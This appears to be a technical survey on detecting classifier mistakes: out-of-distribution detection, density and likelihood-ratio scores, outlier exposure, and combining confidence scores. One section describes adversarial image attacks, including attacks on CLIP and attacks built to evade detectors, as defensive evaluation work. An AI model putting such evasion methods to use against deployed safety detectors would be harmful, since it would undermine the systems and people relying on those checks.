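Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several classes, so a classifier has good reason to be uncertain about them. Li and colleagues first compared these ambiguous photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a set of images from outside the usual thousand classes. Logit scores separated the two sets with an AUROC of only about 60.

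Classifiers also give many foreign images high confidence. Across 14 ImageNet classifiers and three sets of foreign images, a threshold on the maximum softmax probability (MSP) that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones on average. The figure was over 60% for the max logit, entropy and energy scores too. A random score would accept 95% of foreign images, so these scores help somewhat, but they still accept most foreign images.

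The MSP did even worse with a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution inputs were sentence pairs based on image captions. At the same kind of threshold, the MSP accepted 95.6% of them, no better than chance. But these pairs have the same three labels as the training data, so many of the accepted predictions may have been correct.

A misclassification detector is often right to give low scores to ambiguous familiar images, even though an OOD test penalizes those scores. *When Accuracy Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a similar overlap in classifiers trained on noisy labels, where low-confidence mistakes on familiar inputs have scores like those of unfamiliar inputs. An operator who rejects both kinds of input doesn't need to tell them apart. The distinction matters if, for example, ambiguous images go to a second reader and unfamiliar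 ones go to someone who decides whether to add a class.

Confident predictions on new classes are a more serious problem. In one small test, Li and colleagues trained a network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified the dogs as trucks about as confidently as it classified real trucks.

### Features the classifier never learned

Feature distances can fail for the same reason. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. They then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs, and the AUROC was 53.7. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so the dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats'.

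This example was chosen to make the problem obvious. To measure it in ImageNet classifiers, they used an oracle test, in which the researchers can use foreign examples that a real detector wouldn't have:

1. Measure the AUROC of the ordinary Mahalanobis distance.
2. Find the principal components of the familiar and foreign features together, then keep the number of components that gives the best Mahalanobis AUROC. The improvement is the error due to *irrelevant features*.
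3. Train a linear classifier to separate familiar features from foreign ones, and test it on held-out images from the same two sets. The amount by which its AUROC falls short of 100 is the error due to *indistinguishable features*.

Suppose, for example, that the three AUROCs are 80, 92 and 95. Irrelevant features then account for 12 points of error, indistinguishable features for 5, and other causes, such as the shape of the Gaussians, for the remaining 3.

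Across four ImageNet networks, keeping only the best components raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 10 points on average. In the two vision transformers, this nearly closed the gap to the linear classifier. The features therefore often contained useful information, but the ordinary Mahalanobis distance mixed it with too much irrelevant variation.

An operator can't easily make the same improvement, because the best components depend on the out-of-distribution data. For one transformer, the 32 components chosen for ImageNet-OOD improved detection of those images but worsened detection of textures and of photographs of plants and animals.

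Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, provide stronger evidence that these improvements don't transfer. They fitted linear detectors to the features of 11 ImageNet networks and of CIFAR-100 networks with six architectures. They tested each detector on new images from a foreign dataset used in fitting, then refitted it without that dataset. For comparison, they used VarRatio, a score that needs no foreign examples and combines the nearest Mahalanobis distance with the variance of the distances across classes.

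| Detector and classifier | AUROC, foreign dataset used in fitting | AUROC, foreign dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Linear fit, ImageNet | 98.9 | 91.7 |
| VarRatio, ImageNet | 89.1 | 89.1 |
| Linear fit, CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.7 |
| VarRatio, CIFAR-100 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

Most of the apparent gain came from learning to recognize particular datasets. On CIFAR-100, the fitted detector did worse on an unseen dataset than the score that used no out-of-distribution examples.

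This supports Li and colleagues' claim that the useful features change from one out-of-distribution dataset to another. It also makes their oracle a less realistic target, since some of its advantage comes from recognizing the dataset it was fitted on. Even a better general-purpose detector might never fully match its performance.

Some reported failures are caused by mistakes in the benchmark. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) examined a document classifier that had been trained on memos, the class meant to be "foreign" to it. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 55.5, which rose to 93.7 after Balachandran removed the memos from the training data and retrained the networks. The AUROC of a perturbation-based detector rose from 32.6, well below chance, to 91.1.

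But correcting the benchmark didn't remove the general problem. In 19 tests without this mistake, a linear classifier that had seen foreign examples separated them from familiar ones with AUROCs between 87 and 100, and no detector that hadn't seen such examples matched it. Balachandran also checked 24 standard pairs of familiar and foreign datasets for signs of the same mistake. The check flagged only CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, which Balachandran attributes to the pair being unusually difficult.

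### Why input density is no cure

A density model of the inputs avoids relying on features learned for classification, but it has a different problem. According to Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, the best possible score for detecting foreign inputs is the likelihood ratio:

p(x | OOD) / p(x | training data)

For any given share of familiar inputs rejected, a detector catches the most foreign inputs by rejecting those with the highest ratio of probability density among foreign inputs to density among familiar ones. This follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Heng and Soh also used for ordinary mistakes. A density model estimates only the denominator of this ratio, the density among familiar inputs.

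Li and colleagues illustrate this with single numbers as inputs. The training data follow N(0, 1), a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, and the foreign data follow N(2, 1).

| x | Density in training data | Density in foreign data | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.054 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 |
| 0 | 0.399 | 0.054 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.399 | 7.4 |

A perfect density model gives x = −2 and x = 2 the same score, although the ratio is about 3,000 times higher at 2. The model's AUROC is 86, while the ratio's is 92. A wrong model centred on −2 also reaches 92, because its density falls steadily as x moves towards the foreign data. Li and colleagues point out that detection is best in the limit as the model's centre goes to negative infinity, where its fit to the training data is infinitely bad.

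A wrong density model helps only if its error happens to be in a useful direction. If the foreign data were centred on −2 instead of 2, the model centred on −2 would have an AUROC of 14, while the correct density would still have 86.

Density also depends on how the input is recorded. Switching pixel brightness from a linear to a logarithmic scale multiplies an image's density by a factor that depends on the image. This can reverse which of two images has the higher density. The likelihood ratio between two models for the same image doesn't change, because the factor cancels.

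Real generative models can assign much higher likelihood to out-of-distribution images than to in-distribution ones. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* trained a normalizing flow on CIFAR-10 and measured the likelihood of test images in bits per dimension, where lower means more likely. The CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464, and images of house numbers averaged 2.389. Each image has 3,072 dimensions, so the log-likelihood of the house-number images was about 3,300 bits higher on average.

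A flow trained on CIFAR-10 gave images of house numbers a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. Two other kinds of generative model had the same problem, so it isn't specific to flows. A flow trained on house numbers, however, didn't give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood. For a simplified type of flow, the means and variances of the pixels in the two datasets partly explain the difference in likelihood.

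Even a perfect density model can fail on out-of-distribution images whose pixel values vary less than those in the training data. Suppose each image has 3,072 independent Gaussian pixel values with mean 0, and the variance is 1 in the training data but 1/4 in the out-of-distribution data. The out-of-distribution images are closer to the mean, where the density is highest, so the model assigns them a higher likelihood than nearly all the training images.

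One response is to check whether an input is *typical* instead of whether its density is high. In this example, the squared length is usually close to 3,072 for a training image and about 768 for a foreign image, so checking it would easily separate them. Li and colleagues object that this test requires choosing which property to check. The average pixel value, for instance, would be close to zero for both sets, so both would look typical.

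### Uncertainty about the model

Some methods try to detect out-of-distribution inputs by estimating *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could remove. An ensemble, for example, can estimate it from how much its members' predictions differ.

Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty disappears as the amount of training data grows, whereas out-of-distribution inputs don't. They tested this on a classifier of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks by estimating the uncertainty in its final layer. As they added training data, detection got worse and approached the performance of an ordinary classifier with a single set of weights. This shows that ensembles measure something other than whether an input is out of distribution, though they may still be useful because real ensembles never have unlimited data.

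Paplhám and colleagues compared 14 uncertainty methods on CIFAR-10 images that each had about 50 human labels, which let them estimate how much worse each prediction was than the best possible one. They ranked the methods by how well they identified this avoidable error, and again by how well they detected out-of-distribution images. The correlation between the two rankings was only 0.18 when the out-of-distribution images were similar to CIFAR-10 and 0.04 when they were very different. The avoidable-error ranking had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking for selective prediction, which uses the total error.

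Some researchers have changed their evaluations as a result. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites Li and colleagues to explain why it doesn't judge epistemic uncertainty by OOD detection, though it still reports OOD results in an appendix.

### Pretraining on broader data

Pretraining on more varied images might help a classifier that fails because it never learned the right features. Pearce and colleagues took a network pretrained on ImageNet, fine-tuned it separately on each of five tasks, and used images from the other four as out-of-distribution inputs. Softmax entropy had an average AUROC of 99.5, and the density model had nearly 100. These scores are much higher than in the tests without pretraining, but those tests used different datasets. Separating satellite images from flowers or pets is probably easy, so we can't attribute the whole gain to pretraining.

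Li and colleagues found a smaller improvement on the much harder ImageNet-OOD. MSP thresholds that accepted 95% of in-distribution images also accepted 83% of out-of-distribution images with a ResNet-18, and 56% with the giant version of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained on a very large collection of internet images. Indistinguishable features still accounted for more than 5 points of AUROC error with DINOv2. The best of six practical scores also performed worse than the oracle at every model size.

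Broad pretraining can also make a benchmark too easy. ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, a larger collection used to pretrain some networks. Li and colleagues found that detection improved sharply for these networks, although their accuracy hardly changed. Operators still benefit if a network has learned about likely foreign classes in advance, but the result provides little evidence about detecting classes that were also missing from the pretraining data.

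### Training with outliers

A more direct remedy is to include foreign examples in training. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, trained detectors with an additional dataset of outliers and found that this significantly improved detection in both image and language tasks. For a classifier, the training loss can be written as:

loss = usual loss on familiar images + α × loss on outliers

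The second loss, weighted by α, compares the softmax probabilities on an outlier with equal probabilities for every class. With ten classes, this loss is 2.3 if the classifier spreads its probability evenly and 6.1 if it gives 99% to one class and divides the rest equally. Training therefore discourages confident predictions on outliers.

Li and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of other classes as outliers. Detection improved on most sets of new classes but not on handwritten digits, which look very different from the outliers. The classifier's accuracy also fell on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, and it fell by more than 10% on images of the known classes that looked different from these.

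Training a network to be uncertain about unfamiliar images can make it misclassify an image it would otherwise have recognized, such as a fox in light fog. This is a serious drawback when the aim is to catch wrong predictions, because the detector might correctly reject a prediction that was wrong only because of the training.

Adding an extra class for "anything else" has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network could detect bottles and cans, but not hamsters and mice, which resemble porcupines more than they resemble cups.

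Training a detector on out-of-distribution examples is less likely to inflate its test results when it learns very little from them. Lee and Kang found no inflation when they used a separate out-of-distribution dataset to choose a single constant in a Mahalanobis-based score. They did find inflation when they fitted more flexible detectors or tuned the constant on the same out-of-distribution dataset they used for testing.

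### Estimating the likelihood ratio

Likelihood-ratio methods add a second model to compare with the density model. *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2019) presents such a method for recognizing DNA sequences from unknown bacteria. An ordinary density model separated these from familiar sequences with an AUROC of only 62.6.

"Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection" attributes much of a density model's failure to detect DNA from unfamiliar bacteria to GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C. This share varies from 16.5% to 75% among bacteria and strongly affected the likelihood. A foreign sequence could therefore get a high likelihood because of its GC-content, even if it lacked the specific patterns found in the known bacteria.

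Their method trains a second density model on altered copies of the training sequences, with a random selection of the letters replaced. A replacement rate of 10% to 20% usually worked well. The alterations destroy most of the specific patterns but should preserve the general background, so the second model learns mainly the background. The score is:

log p(x | main model) − log p(x | background model)

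If the background and the specific patterns are independent, and both models describe the background equally well, the background's contribution cancels in the likelihood ratio. Ren and colleagues report that this ratio detected out-of-distribution inputs considerably better than the ordinary likelihood for both DNA and images.

*Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) objects that the method needs a second trained model, that both models have to represent the background equally well, and that the background model has two settings to tune. Ren and colleagues tuned theirs on a separate set of out-of-distribution inputs, although they also found that simulated ones could work. For DNA, they tuned on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 and tested on later discoveries, which is close to what an operator would have to do.

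Zhang and Wischik, in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, argue that the likelihood ratio is a principled approach, not just a fix for density models. The Neyman–Pearson lemma supports this, but only if the background model in the ratio resembles the out-of-distribution data. In the example with training data from N(0, 1) and out-of-distribution data from N(2, 1), using N(0, 4) as the background model would rank inputs exactly as the training density does, and the AUROC would remain at 86. Choosing a background model therefore means guessing what the out-of-distribution inputs will look like.

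The relative Mahalanobis distance relies on a similar assumption, using a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data as its background model. Li and colleagues found that, for vision transformers on ImageNet-OOD, it detected out-of-distribution inputs little or no better than the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and sometimes worse.

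## Why detectors fail on adversarial inputs

An attacker makes an adversarial input by slightly altering an image, and researchers usually limit the alteration with a budget. A budget of 8/255, for example, allows each pixel value to change by at most 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. People rarely notice a change this small, but it can alter both the predicted class and the confidence score. Whether a softmax detector catches the mistake depends largely on how far the attack continues after the prediction changes.

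### How an attack changes the confidence

Suppose the reddish animal from the earlier example is a dog, so the network's original prediction is correct. The table gives made-up logits for the original photograph and for two altered copies that the network labels "fox".

| Photograph | Dog | Fox | Cat | MSP | Logit margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.5 |
| Altered, just past the boundary | 3.2 | 3.3 | 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.1 |
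| Altered, far past the boundary | 1.0 | 7.0 | 0.5 | 0.996 | 6.0 |

At the boundary between two classes, both have the same probability, so neither can exceed 0.5. An attack that stops just past the boundary therefore leaves the maximum softmax probability (MSP) at about 0.5 or lower. A detector with an MSP threshold of 0.75 rejects the image, as it would reject an ordinary image that the classifier can't clearly identify as a dog or a fox.

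The other attack keeps raising the probability of "fox" after the label has changed. The MSP rises with it, and the wrong prediction ends up scoring higher than the original correct one. Any threshold that accepts the original photograph also accepts this altered copy.

The logit margin and the max logit also rise. Temperature scaling doesn't solve the problem either. At T = 2, the MSP is still higher for the copy far past the boundary (0.92) than for the original (0.61).

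### An early comparison of three scores

Aigrain and Detyniecki (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples and Other Misclassifications in Neural Networks by Introspection*, tested the MSP and two other scores against both kinds of attack. One was the trust score, which compares an image's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. The other was the output of a small three-layer network trained on the classifier's logits to output 1 for correct predictions and 0 for wrong ones.

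The table gives the scores' AUROCs, as percentages, for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Each AUROC measures how well a score separates correct predictions on unaltered images from one kind of wrong prediction.

| Source of the wrong predictions | MSP | Trust score | Logit network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors | 67.6 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| One-step attack (FGSM) | 89.5 | 90.7 | 94.4 |
| Iterative attack (BIM) | 14.4 | 56.1 | 97.9 |
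| Boundary-seeking attack (DeepFool) | 95.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |

The MSP's 14.4 means that an attacked image scored higher than a correct prediction about 86% of the time. A threshold that accepted 95% of correct predictions also accepted 99.9% of attacked images.

Reversing the score would correct this ranking, but it would also lower the AUROC from 67.6 to 32.4 for ordinary errors and from 95.0 to 5.0 for the boundary-seeking attack.

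The MSP performed best on the boundary-seeking attack. Aigrain and Detyniecki attribute this to the classifier's low confidence on the attacked images, which had an average MSP of 54.0%, compared with 94.8% for correctly classified handwritten digits.

The figures for ordinary errors need some caution because Aigrain and Detyniecki made these errors by covering part of each image with a black patch and keeping the images that the classifier then got wrong. These errors are closer to mistakes on damaged images than to the in-distribution mistakes in most other tests, which may be why all three scores did badly on them.

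The logit network, the apparent winner, had an important advantage because its training set contained 5,000 ordinary images and 700 examples from each source of trouble, including all three attacks in the table. It was then tested on new examples of the same attacks, so the 97.9 shows that a network can learn to recognize a familiar attack from the logits, but not how well it would do on an attack it hadn't seen. Even with this training, it did worse than the MSP on the boundary-seeking attack. Aigrain and Detyniecki name the need for attacked training examples as one of the method's main drawbacks.

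They also suggest that logits help because an attack can raise the softmax probability of a wrong class more easily by lowering the other logits than by raising that class's own logit. The softmax probabilities would then not show that all the logits had fallen. For a digit classifier, the largest logit averaged 16.5 on correctly classified images, 10.8 after the iterative attack and 3.4 after the boundary-seeking one.

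Later tests on larger images and other networks found that the max logit and the energy score are not good at detecting attacked images. Both scores would be good at this if attacked images always had low logits.

### Later tests with fixed attacks

Lorenz, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors*, tested 16 scores that don't require retraining the classifier. They attacked the classifier but not the detectors, and measured how well each score separated attacked images from unaltered ones. The table gives some of their AUROCs for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

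| Score | CIFAR-10, iterative | CIFAR-10, boundary-seeking | ImageNet, iterative | ImageNet, boundary-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 43.6 | 86.9 | 4.1 | 60.8 |
| ODIN | 33.3 | 84.0 | 0.9 | 65.5 |
| Energy score | 39.6 | 84.7 | 0.1 | 63.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.2 | 85.8 | 55.7 | 58.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.5 | 79.6 | 99.95 | 49.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 82.7 | 85.8 | 95.2 | 65.1 |

Nearly every ImageNet image altered by the iterative attack had a higher energy score than nearly every unaltered one. The max logit gave almost the same results as the energy score in all four tests, so attacked images do not always have low logits.

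The boundary-seeking attack was also much harder to detect on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The ImageNet classifier is only 76% accurate, so many unaltered images probably have a low MSP too, which makes it hard to tell them apart from attacked images.

The Mahalanobis distance detected the iterative attack almost perfectly on ImageNet, probably because the attack changed the features to raise one class's probability but made them unlike those of any training image. On the same network, the distance was no better than chance at detecting the boundary-seeking attack, and its AUROC was only 52.9 for the one-step attack. A test with only one attack could therefore greatly overstate or understate how well the detector works on others.

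Kalita and Singh varied the budget of an iterative attack on 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10. They had predicted in advance that their consistency score, which measures how stable a prediction is when the image changes slightly, would detect attacked images better than the MSP. These are the AUROCs for separating unaltered images from attacked ones:

| Score | Budget 2/255 | Budget 4/255 | Budget 8/255 |
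|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Energy score | 0.366 | 0.106 | 0.022 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Consistency score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Movement of the features | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

At the smallest budget, the consistency score reached 0.83 and the MSP 0.37. The consistency score beat the MSP in all 42 runs at every budget. It also separated correct from wrong predictions much better in a mixture of unaltered and attacked images (0.87 against 0.32 at the smallest budget). The small image changes used to compute the consistency score had added nothing to the MSP for ordinary mistakes. They help here because the attack has made the logits misleading, so testing changed copies of the image provides information that the original logits no longer contain.

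A larger budget makes the MSP worse because it lets the attack raise the wrong class's probability further. The consistency score also gets worse, probably because a prediction far past the boundary is less likely to change when the image is slightly blurred or rotated. The Mahalanobis score improves, which suggests that larger alterations push the features further from the training data. The best score in the table measures how far the features move under the same slight blurs and rotations, whether or not the label changes.

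Newer vision-language models have the same weakness. In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2025) attacked CLIP on 16 datasets with three kinds of attack and a perturbation budget of only 1/255. On most of the datasets, all three attacks lowered both CLIP's accuracy and the entropy of its softmax probabilities, so CLIP became more confident as it made more mistakes. With a budget of 2/255, an iterative attack reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 88% to under 1%.

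Lu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on attacked images so that attacks would no longer suppress its uncertainty. In the version trained with the larger budget, average accuracy under the iterative attack rose from almost zero to 22%, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 64% to 45%, a large loss for an operator who expects few attacks.

### Attackers who know about the detector

All the results so far come from attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Detectors that do well against such attacks often fail against an attacker who knows how the detector works. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) surveyed ten detection methods and concluded that the properties researchers had thought intrinsic to adversarial inputs were not. Many of the methods failed even when the attacker didn't know which defence was in use.

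Knowing about the detector helps an attacker little when it uses softmax scores, because an attack on the classifier alone can already give wrong predictions very high scores. This knowledge matters much more for density scores. A Mahalanobis detector may catch an attack because the altered image has unusual features, but nothing guarantees that every successful alteration has them.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) tested each detector with attacks aimed directly at it, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. The last column gives the share of successful attacks that the detector accepted.

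| Detector | AUROC | Attacks accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 2.7 | 99% |
| Energy score | 1.9 | 99% |
| Mahalanobis without feature correlations | 0.6 | 100% |
| Logistic model of internal activations | 3.0 | 98% |
| Separate verifier network | 79.1 | 57% |

The Mahalanobis detector did worst. Kalita and Singh's Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.875 against an attack with the same budget, but that attack was not designed to evade it. The two studies used different networks and slightly different versions of the distance, so their AUROCs are only roughly comparable. On the other two datasets that Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested, the AUROC was 0.162 and 0.118, still far below chance.

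The verifier in the last row is a second copy of the classifier, trained to recover the correct label from attacked images. Its confidence score is the probability it assigns to the original classifier's prediction. Its training included attacks designed to fool both networks. In a single comparison run, the AUROC fell from 81.7 to 1.0 when those attacks were left out.

The verifier still doesn't work against every kind of attack. It was trained on attacks that limit the change to each pixel. When the attack instead limited the total size of the change across the image, the AUROC fell to 64.5 and the verifier accepted 96% of the successful attacks.

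Kalita and Singh also tested their consistency score against an attack that took the score into account. The AUROC for separating unaltered from attacked images fell to 0.09 with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 0.05 with 8/255, which means the score usually rated attacked images as more trustworthy than unaltered ones. But this attack changed the prediction in only 6% and 9% of cases, compared with 98% and 100% when the attack did not account for the score, and the classifier still labeled most of the attacked images correctly. The score still separated correct from wrong predictions on the attacked images, with AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.82.

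A less extreme version of the same attack, with a budget of 8/255, changed 86% of predictions, while the detection AUROC was only 0.67. This weakens the case that an attacker can fool either the classifier or the detector, but not both. Kalita and Singh didn't try stronger attacks and don't claim that the score is robust.

### Why robust detection is hard

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting altered images is closely linked to classifying them correctly, even though a detector only has to flag that something is wrong. A detector that is robust to every alteration up to some size can be turned into a classifier that is robust to alterations of half that size.

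Take an unaltered image that the system accepts and classifies correctly. Suppose that the system either rejects or correctly classifies every altered copy within a distance ε. The new classifier receives a copy altered by at most ε/2 and works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts the copy, use the predicted label. It must be correct, because the copy is within ε of the original.
2. If the detector rejects the copy, search all the images within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the original is among them.
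3. Use the label of the image found. That image is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original, so its label must also be correct.

The search in step 2 would take far too long with a real network to be a practical way to build a classifier, but it is useful for checking published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier much more robust than any that existed.

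One of these was Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis detector. Its published results on CIFAR-10 implied an accuracy of at least 81% with a budget of 10/255, while the best robust classifier reached 59%. The 81% figure assumes that the results, which came from tests of particular attacks, hold for every attack. A detector from Hendrycks and Gimpel's separate paper on adversarial images implied at least 76% on ImageNet, compared with 30% for the best classifier.

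The proof doesn't rule out such a detector, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than the practical ones used for comparison. Tramèr doubts that this explains the gap, because lack of training data seems to limit robustness more than lack of computing power. CIFAR-10 classifiers can already learn to resist attacks on all their training images, but they do much worse on new ones. The more likely explanation is that most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks.

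### What a credible test includes

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, call tests with attacks that ignore the defence "necessary but not sufficient". Their advice and the later studies point to several requirements:

- **A stated threat model.** The paper should state what the attacker wants, knows and can change. It should assume that the attacker knows how the detector works. Secrecy is reasonable only for something small and easy to replace, like a cryptographic key.
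- **Direct attacks on every detector.** This includes the baselines, since an attack designed for one score may be weak against another.
- **Attacks that the detector didn't train on.** *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains its detector on one family of attacks and tests it on four others, as well as on attacks that take the detector into account.
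- **Evidence that the attacks work.** Vashagh and Razavi-Far checked that every altered image stayed within its budget and reported how often the attacks succeeded. Otherwise, a weak attack can make a detector look strong.
- **Results on unaltered images.** A detector could stop every attack by rejecting everything, so the paper also needs to report accuracy and false alarms without an attack.

*A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) tests a detector that reads several layers. The tests include a useful check of how the detector responds to harmless changes in the images, which it shouldn't mistake for attacks.

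Adversarial tests can be worthwhile even when nobody is likely to attack the system. Carlini and colleagues point out that a million random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a billion cases. A deliberate search for the worst case is much more likely to find it.

The results should also include performance at a threshold that an operator could use. At a threshold that rejected about 6% of unaltered images, the verifier accepted more than half of the successful attacks, even though its AUROC of 79.1 looks respectable.

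## Combining scores and choosing thresholds

A deployed detector should reject both ordinary mistakes and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which arrive mixed together. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is usually the better score for ordinary mistakes, but density scores can detect some OOD inputs that get a high MSP. Researchers have either set a separate threshold for each kind of score or merged the two into one number. Both approaches require choosing a threshold on old data, and it may not work on new data.

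### Two scores with two thresholds

Under the rule that Li, Sha and colleagues propose, the detector accepts a prediction only if its OOD score and its confidence score both reach their thresholds. The earlier example of two classes on a line shows why this can help. Suppose the detector requires an MSP of at least 0.9 and a squared distance of at most 9:

| x | MSP | Squared distance to the nearest mean | Decision |
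|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | reject (MSP too low) |
| 4 | 0.9999999 | 4 | accept |
| 10 | 1 | 64 | reject (too far away) |

Neither score could make all three of these decisions alone.

To measure such a pair of scores, they define DS-F1, where DS stands for double scoring. Take 100 familiar images, of which the classifier gets 80 right, and 50 foreign ones. Suppose the detector accepts 70 correct predictions, 6 mistakes and 10 foreign images. The counts are then:

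- **True accepts:** the 70 correct predictions that it accepts.
- **False accepts:** 16, made up of the 6 mistakes and the 10 foreign images.
- **False rejects:** 30, which is every familiar image without an accepted correct prediction.

Precision is 70/86 = 0.81 and recall is 70/100 = 0.70. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 0.75. DS-F1 is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds.

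The definition of a false reject oddly includes the 14 mistakes that the detector correctly rejected, and the 6 accepted mistakes count as both false accepts and false rejects. Rejecting a mistake still raises F1, because it improves precision. But even a perfect detector would have a recall of only 0.80 here and an F1 of 0.89, so F1 depends on the classifier's accuracy as well as the detector's quality. F1 also falls when the test includes more foreign images, which makes values from different test sets hard to compare.

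The table gives results for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on OpenOOD, a standard benchmark for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. The near-OOD images come from CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, and the far-OOD images show digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. "Gram" is a score based on correlations between a layer's features.

| Score | Alone, near | Alone, far | With the MSP, near | With the MSP, far |
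|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67.4 | 57.0 | – | – |
| Energy score | 66.6 | 57.4 | 67.4 | 57.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 56.2 | 47.8 | 67.4 | 57.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 67.1 | 57.5 | 67.7 | 58.3 |
| Gram | 53.2 | 46.1 | 67.4 | 59.2 |

Adding a second score to the MSP barely helps on near images but improves results by up to 2.1 points on far images. Gram is the worst score in the table when used alone, yet it improves the MSP most on far images, so a score's own performance is a poor guide to what it adds when combined.

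The contrast between near and far is less clear on other networks. With DINOv3, a large transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet, the best second score raised F1 by 1.4 points on near images and by about 0.9 on far ones. On CIFAR-100, a new training recipe helped more than a second score did. It raised the F1 of the MSP alone to 70.7 on near images and 61.4 on far ones, partly by raising accuracy from 77.3% to 81.7%.

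DS-F1 is an upper bound on what an operator would get, because its thresholds are the best ones for the same data it is measured on. It can never be lower than the F1 of either score alone, since the other score's threshold can be set low enough to accept everything. In a more realistic test, Li, Sha and colleagues chose thresholds on a mixture of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images, then applied them to a mixture of CIFAR-100 images and handwritten digits. The OOD score was ReAct, which caps unusually large features before computing a score from the logits.

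| F1 | MSP only | ReAct only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation mixture | 31.5 | 31.7 | 33.2 |
| Test mixture, validation thresholds | 24.4 | 24.9 | 26.0 |
| Test mixture, best thresholds for it | 27.2 | 30.3 | 31.9 |

Using both scores helped in every row, but the choice of thresholds mattered more. With the validation thresholds, using both gained only 1.1 points over ReAct alone, while the best thresholds for the test mixture would have gained 5.9. The best MSP threshold in the pair was 0.927 on the validation mixture and 0.371 on the test mixture.

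### SIRC: softmax confidence with a penalty

A single merged score needs only one threshold. In *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, Xia and Bouganis (2022) first explain why replacing the MSP with an OOD score often fails. In one of their tests, the energy score beat the MSP at OOD detection only because it gave higher scores to in-distribution images that the classifier got wrong, which improves measured OOD detection. It was no better than the MSP at separating OOD images from correct predictions.

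Their method, SIRC, keeps the MSP and lowers it when a statistic of the features looks unusual. One such statistic is the sum of the features' absolute values. Another is the negative of the residual, where the residual is the length of the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of variation in the training data. With F for the statistic, m for its mean on familiar images and s for its standard deviation, the score is:

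SIRC = −(1 − MSP) × (1 + exp((m − 3s − F)/s))

| MSP | Feature statistic | SIRC score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | at its mean | −0.21 |
| 0.80 | 3 standard deviations below | −0.40 |
| 0.80 | 5 standard deviations below | −1.68 |
| 0.99 | 5 standard deviations below | −0.08 |

For most familiar images the exponential is close to zero, so SIRC ranks them almost as the MSP does. The penalty grows quickly once the statistic is more than three standard deviations below its mean. But the penalty multiplies 1 − MSP, which is tiny for a confident prediction. An image with an MSP of 0.99 would need a statistic six standard deviations below the mean to rank as low as an ordinary image with an MSP of 0.80. SIRC therefore largely preserves the ranking of ordinary predictions but still accepts some very confident predictions on foreign images.

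The experiment used a ResNet-50 trained on 200 ImageNet classes and tested on nine sets of out-of-distribution images. The table shows what each score wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the correct predictions.

| Score | Ordinary mistakes accepted | Foreign images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 52% | 43% |
| SIRC (MSP and residual) | 52% | 35% |
| Negative entropy | 54% | 38% |
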